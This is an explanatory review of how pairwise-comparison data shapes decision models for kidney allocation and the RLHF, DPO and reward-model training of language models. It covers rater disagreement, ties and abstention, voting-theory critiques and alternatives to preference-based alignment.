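*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) builds a model around these findings. In the first stage, an *editing rule* transforms each attribute, for example by turning the number of dependents into "some" or "none". The rule for one attribute may depend on the value of another. In the second stage, the model adds up the edited values for each patient and converts the difference between the totals into a probability, usually with the logit formula.

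For one participant in the earlier stability study, the model suggested that the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and that extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. A plain logit model showed neither pattern, but its predictions were nearly as accurate, with 76 percent correct compared with 78 percent for the other model.

Across the whole dataset, the new model predicted 90 percent of choices correctly in both studies, and logistic regression predicted 90 and 89 percent. The new model did better than logistic regression on simulated people programmed to use thresholds and similar rules (89 percent against 85), but an existing flexible method reached 88 percent. The case for editing rules therefore rests mainly on what people said in interviews and on how easy the fitted model is to read. A patient who asks why she was passed over may get a better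 explanation from the new model. Like the logit model, it gives every patient a score, so it assumes that respondents can rank any two patients.

### Language models rarely flip the coin

Large language models can also answer these questions, and hospitals already use some of them for other tasks. Dickerson and colleagues gave kidney dilemmas to nine models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models may behave differently.

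In one experiment, the researchers put 14 questions from *Indecision Modeling* to each model 60 times. People had chosen the less popular patient in 17 percent of their answers. For the eight models with reported figures, the share was between 0.2 and 6 percent. But the human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people, whereas 60 runs of one model show only how much that model varies. A single person asked repeatedly about easy pairs is also about 99 percent consistent. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one model for many patients, so what matters is whether its answers reflect the range of public views. That is a fair point about deployment, but it doesn't show that the models are more rigid than an individual person.

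The coin-flip results avoid this problem, since individual people do choose the coin. The models had the same option but hardly ever used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. The researchers then replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely chose these statements.

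Some language models also chose by one attribute regardless of the others. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the lighter drinker. People generally put age before drinking too, but they would choose an older patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Their choices were compatible with the standard model's assumption of continuity, while there was no sign in these language models' choices that anything could make up for a loss on their main attribute.

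Training can make language models choose the coin, and so express indecision, more often. Dickerson and colleagues further trained four smaller open models on 30 answers from each of 132 people, then tested them on ten more from each person. None of the four expressed indecision before training, but they often did afterwards. The accuracy of the best model, Qwen 3 14B, rose from 45 to 66 percent, compared with 64 percent for a simple decision tree.

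More than 60 percent of the trained models' coin flips still came where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues see this as a failure to learn when indecision is appropriate. But the models received only a description of the two patients and no information about the person answering. If people flip a coin 30 percent of the time, as they did in McElfresh's first study, and a program flips at random equally often, 70 percent of its flips will come where the person made a choice, and it will miss 70 percent of the person's flips. The trained models did little better than that, perhaps partly because hesitation depends on the person as much as on the patients.

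## Pairwise comparisons in the training of language models

Developers train chatbots partly on the same kind of data that set the weights in the kidney program. A *rater* reads a user's request and two possible answers, and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to score any text the chatbot might write, including answers to requests that no rater has seen.

### From comparisons to rewards

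A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of documents, and then usually to imitate good answers written by experts. Comparisons come in at the next stage, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which Zeng and colleagues describe in three steps:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same request.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, a neural network that turns a request and an answer into a single number, the reward.
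3. They adjust the language model so that its answers earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

If r is the reward, the reward model predicts

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option logit with rewards in place of systematic utilities. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, as survey analysts do. If raters pick A over B in 60 percent of comparisons, the fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

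In the third step, developers maximise the average reward minus β times the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. At the optimum, each answer has the probability

p(answer) = p₀(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

where p₀ is its probability under the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is another logit formula, with 1/β in the role of the scale. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1. The gap of 0.41 then multiplies the odds of A by 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58, and the tuned model chooses A over B 98 percent of the time. If β were 1, it would do so 60 percent of the time. A modest majority among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed habit of the chatbot.

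*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive it by solving the formula above for the reward and subtracting:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))]

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on raters' choices between two answers to the same request, without first training a separate reward model. It scores each answer by the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability. The score also includes a term, Z, which depends only on the request and so cancels when the two answers are compared. Developers put the difference between the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjust the language model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If training has raised the probability of answer A by a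 larger factor than that of answer B, the formula treats A as the better answer. DPO makes the same assumptions about the raters as fitting a separate reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula.

### The survey assumptions without the survey design

Reward models make the same assumptions as the logit model: preferences are complete and transitive, raters always choose one of the two responses, and the random terms follow the same Gumbel distribution in every comparison. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) relaxes the last assumption by leaving the distribution of the random terms unspecified. It still uses a common reward for all raters, so it ranks every pair of responses.

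A good fit doesn't show that anyone has such a ranking. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly whenever the preferred and rejected answers to a request come independently from two sources. A developer could take good answers from a strong model and bad ones from a weak model, and label every good answer as preferred. The Bradley-Terry model would fit these data exactly, although nobody had compared any answers. When the data don't fit, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often.

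Chatbot comparisons also lack much of what makes a designed survey informative. A survey analyst varies price and travel time independently, but two chatbot answers differ in length, tone and accuracy at once. If the accurate answers also tend to be longer, you can't tell from the choices whether raters liked the accuracy or the length. Raters also judge on behalf of somebody else, following a company's instructions about what counts as a good answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values as further influences on their choices. Developers usually pool the choices without recording in the reward model who made them, and the data contain few repeated questions.

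### Three ways to get 60 percent

Suppose that raters pick A over B in 60 percent of comparisons. At least three quite different populations would produce this figure:

| Population | Same rater gives the same answer twice | Two different raters agree | Say "cannot decide" if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% firmly prefer A, 40% firmly prefer B | 100% | 52% | 0% |
| Every rater leans towards A, 60 to 40 | 52% | 52% | 0% |
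| 20% firmly prefer A, 80% cannot decide and guess | 60% | 52% | 80% |

The fitted gap is 0.41 in each case, and with β at 0.1 the chatbot would give A almost every time, even though the right response differs from case to case.

When raters firmly disagree, the 40 percent in the minority have not made a mistake. The developer should find out what separates the groups and have the chatbot either adapt to the user or ask which kind of answer she wants. If everyone has to get the same answer, someone must decide openly how to weigh the groups' preferences.

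If every rater leans toward A, it is reasonable to treat the minority answers as noise. The chatbot should then usually give A, though B would be only slightly worse.

In the third population, A is a sensible default because nobody prefers B, but the developer shouldn't report that most people want A. If the undecided raters find the answers equally good, either will do for them. If they can't rank the answers because A is more accurate and B is kinder, the chatbot could explain the difference and let the user choose, or the developer could give raters more information and ask again.

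Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no amount of anonymous forced-choice data can distinguish such cases. They measure the persistent part of the disagreement by asking the same raters twice. Half of this part equals the rate at which different raters disagree minus the rate at which raters disagree with themselves. In the table, this difference is 48 percentage points for the first population, zero for the second and 8 for the third.

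Repeats alone can't show how many raters are undecided. If half the raters pick A 80 percent of the time and the other half pick it 40 percent of the time, the first two columns are the same as for the third population, although nobody is undecided. Letting raters abstain resolves this. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeats and abstentions together identify all three quantities in their model: the average leaning, the persistent disagreement and the share who don't have a strict preference. That share still doesn't separate ties, refusals and answers a rater can't compare.

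They tested the method only on simulated data that satisfied their assumptions, including that undecided raters who have to choose pick either answer with equal probability. In McElfresh's kidney survey, people who would rather have flipped a coin seemed to lean towards the majority's choice when they had to pick. Real raters may do the same, or pick whichever answer looks longer, and then even the average leaning is uncertain.

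### What happens when raters are pooled

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students. If the information slightly annoys 80 percent of users, who each lose 1 unit of utility, and the other 20 percent each gain 10 units, mentioning the grant raises average utility by 1.2 units. But a response that mentions it loses 80 percent of comparisons with one that doesn't, so the reward model scores it lower.

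If raters see all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other answers. With more than two answers, this ranking can override a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank A first, B second and C last, while 40 percent rank B first, C second and A last. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its average is 60 percent. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C always, so its average is 70 percent, and it ranks above A even though most raters prefer A.

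The fitted reward of B is then about 0.31 higher than that of A. Without C in the data, A's was 0.41 higher. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, has reversed the order of A and B, although 60 percent of raters still prefer A to B.

In a simulation of RLHF in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a model trained on data with two options nearly always chose the majority's favourite. When a third option was added to the data, the trained model nearly always chose the other of the original two. The paper calls this a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The result is consistent with the logit model's assumption of independence, which covers choices only once the rewards are fixed. Here the rewards themselves depend on which other answers the raters saw.

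The assumption also causes the red-bus problem in text. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) points out that a person choosing between the messages "dog" and "cat" should be no less likely to choose "dog" when "feline" is added. A logit model predicts that "dog" will become less likely, and the same problem can arise with any answer because it can be reworded in many ways.

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO also ranks answers by Borda count, and that the result depends on which answers the developer sampled. In one example with two equally large groups of raters, raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent changes which of the other two DPO favours, even with unlimited data. In another, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, which have the lowest average reward. Shirali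 and colleagues count this as a fault. But medium summaries are the only ones that give every user something, so the stronger objection is that the developer never chose this compromise.

Pooling can also be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the hidden differences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the fitted rewards rank answers by average utility. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example because people disagree about one answer far more than about the others.

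They also tested a remedy on real data. A public dataset from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, combines comparisons in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The researchers checked how often reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, requests worded to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Models trained on only the helpfulness data did so in 52 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for only the harmlessness data and 25 percent for both. The remedy estimates a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Ranking answers by the bottom of that range reduced the rate from 25 to 13 percent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68 to 66 percent. Ranking them by the middle of the range raised the rate to 32 percent.

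This is good evidence that a model can detect conflicting instructions that nobody recorded. It is weaker evidence about people with different values, because the conflict came from two sets of instructions.

### Borrowing from the theory of voting

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility pooling can lose by comparing the best average any model could achieve with the average a training method delivers in the worst case. The paper assumes that each user's utilities range from 0 to 1 and that her choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. At a scale of 5, a user picks the better of two answers 99 percent of the time when their utilities differ by the full range. At that scale, if each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best average utility.

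The guarantee gets worse as the scale rises, meaning as people choose more consistently. How often someone wavers between close options shows how much she cares about the difference, and that information is lost if she always picks her favourite. Consistent choices help a survey analyst predict behaviour, but they make it harder to add up the interests of different people.

RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees than *Nash learning from human feedback*, which, roughly, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the example with A, B and C, it would choose A. Gölz and colleagues prove that its guarantee is about the best possible, while the worst-case loss under RLHF can grow exponentially with the scale when the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. These results cover every possible population, so they don't show how large the loss is for today's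 chatbots. Nash learning would still leave out the Pell Grant if 80 percent of raters always voted against it.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from separate estimates of each person's or group's preferences and combines them by an explicit rule. One rule maximises average welfare while limiting the harm to any group. Another adopts the preferences of one person drawn at random, so nobody has a reason to misreport, whereas raters may have one when a developer pools their answers. Stating the rule makes the value judgement visible, but the method requires data about individuals and assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features, which can't be true of someone who is unable to rank two answers.

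### Ties and "unsure"

In the third population of the 60 percent example, where 80 of the 100 raters are undecided, the fitted gap depends heavily on how the developer handles them. If they have to guess, A gets 60 percent of the votes and the fitted gap is 0.41. Counting each abstention as half a vote for each answer gives the same result. If the developer discards the abstentions, A wins all 20 remaining comparisons and the fitted gap grows without limit, unless something else in the training stops it. Taking a majority vote among raters and recording only the winner has the same effect.

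When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, its raters had to pick an answer but could mark the difference as negligible or say they were unsure. Meta trained for a larger reward gap between the two answers when a rater had marked a clear difference, and for no extra gap when the rater was unsure. It still counted an unsure rater's guess as an ordinary vote. Most of what the largest developers now do with such labels is not public.

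Recent research offers alternatives. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight w and replaces the usual probability p of the recorded choice with

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

The weight is 1 for a trusted label, 0 for a reversed label and 0.5 for a forced tie. When the weight is 0.5, the expression equals 0.5 whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has no influence. The method helps if contradictory labels are mistakes. But it uses the fitted model to correct labels that contradict that model, so it could treat a minority's firm preferences as careless errors.

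*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps the split among several raters, such as 60 to 40, instead of only the majority's choice. It uses four public datasets with several labels per comparison. The split shows how much raters disagree but not why, since all three populations in the table have the same split.

Letting raters mark two options as incomparable is still mainly a proposal. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) includes this choice in a general framework for learning from comparisons. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that current methods are "flawed from the start" because raters can't say that two answers are incomparable. That criticism is too strong for simple requests, if raters are as rarely undecided about them as people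 were about simple gambles. It is more plausible when one answer is more honest and the other more comforting.

Replacing human raters with language models would probably make the problem worse. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a person's preferences and asked which of two bundles she would prefer. The two models in one test were always right when the stated preferences determined the answer, but they almost never gave the correct answer, "can't decide", when the preferences left the choice open.

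### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think developers are wrong to aim at satisfying preferences, so better preference data would not resolve their objection. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised what they called the "preferentist" approach. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, summarise its three assumptions: preferences adequately represent values, rational people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and fitting AI to preference data makes it safe. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The papers all cite at least one of four well-known works, three of which are about learning from human feedback, so the sample probably overstates how common this practice is.

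*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a preference ordering mixes values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. The ordering also omits reasons, so a dispute about free speech looks like a difference in taste. Economists have tried to remove distorted preferences, but deciding which ones are distorted requires a view of what is good for people.

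This objection is serious, and survey researchers have faced a version of it. The Dutch man who insisted on annual blood tests had a reason that his choices didn't reveal. Edelman and colleagues also point out that nobody can ask about every possible trade-off, so choosing the questions requires already having a theory of what people value. Health researchers face the same problem when they choose attributes.

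The critics are less convincing about what should replace preferences. Many developers now also give models written principles, but Edelman and colleagues find these principles too vague to guide a model in new situations. They propose "thick models of value", which would represent values together with the reasons for them, but concede that such models are still mostly theoretical.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, provide some evidence for learning from choices. They had 267 American adults choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants later made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict, once from the earlier choices and once from the instructions. Ellis and Huang call the instructions "stated preferences", though survey researchers use the term differently.

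| What the AI agent knew about the participant | New choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices between lotteries with an easy answer | 68% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from hard questions or from questions designed to reveal departures from standard theory. Participants apparently struggled to put their preferences into words, since the instructions that Claude wrote did about as well as the choices. They were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56 percent picked the more accurate agent, which was not significantly better than chance. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4.

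The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically solid but small, about 0.4 of a question in 13. The "two choices" figure also depends on how much the AI agent could predict without knowing anything about the person. Lotteries suit this method because a few numbers describe them completely and the new questions resembled the old ones. Two choices might not reveal how someone wants a chatbot to discuss her divorce.

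Ellis and Huang judged both methods by how well they predicted later choices. This is the right test for an agent that should choose as its owner would, but it can't establish whether people's choices reflect their values, which critics doubt. The experiment shows that people often communicate preferences better by choosing than by writing. Edelman and colleagues could accept this finding and still want to know the reasons behind people's choices.

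### What developers could take from survey research

*Repeated questions* are the easiest practice to adopt. Survey researchers have used them for decades, and the kidney studies repeated them over days, but they have been tested as a way of interpreting chatbot ratings only in simulations. If ten raters each compare A and B twice and all ten repeat their answer, a uniform 60–40 lean is very unlikely, because it would produce this result about once in 700 attempts. Distinguishing the second and third populations by repeats alone would take about 300 raters, since raters would repeat their answers 52 percent of the time in one and 60 percent in the other. Developers would have to pool many similar requests and leave enough time between repeats for raters to forget their first answer.

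Laboratory experiments give good support for offering an "unable to rank" answer, since people used it selectively and mostly seemed to mean it. No one has tested whether it improves chatbots. Like survey respondents, raters would need separate answers for ties and indecision, and developers would have to pay the same for either answer as for a choice. Otherwise raters may use these answers to save effort or avoid them to look diligent.

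Models of differences between raters are standard in survey analysis, but a latent class model needs several answers from each person, so analysts need at least an anonymous identifier for each rater. Shirali and colleagues show mathematically that even two comparisons from the same person allow a partial correction to DPO. With more data, where every type of user labels every comparison, a consistent form of DPO exists, but it can learn only from comparisons on which all types agree. Fitting separate reward models avoids this limitation but requires more training and storage.

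*Checks against later behaviour* have long been used in transport and health, and Ellis and Huang have applied one to AI agents. For chatbots in general use, a comparable check is still only an idea. A developer could ask users a week later whether the advice had helped, and compare their replies with the reward model's scores. Counting how often users return would be easier but riskier, because people also return to things they wish they could give up.
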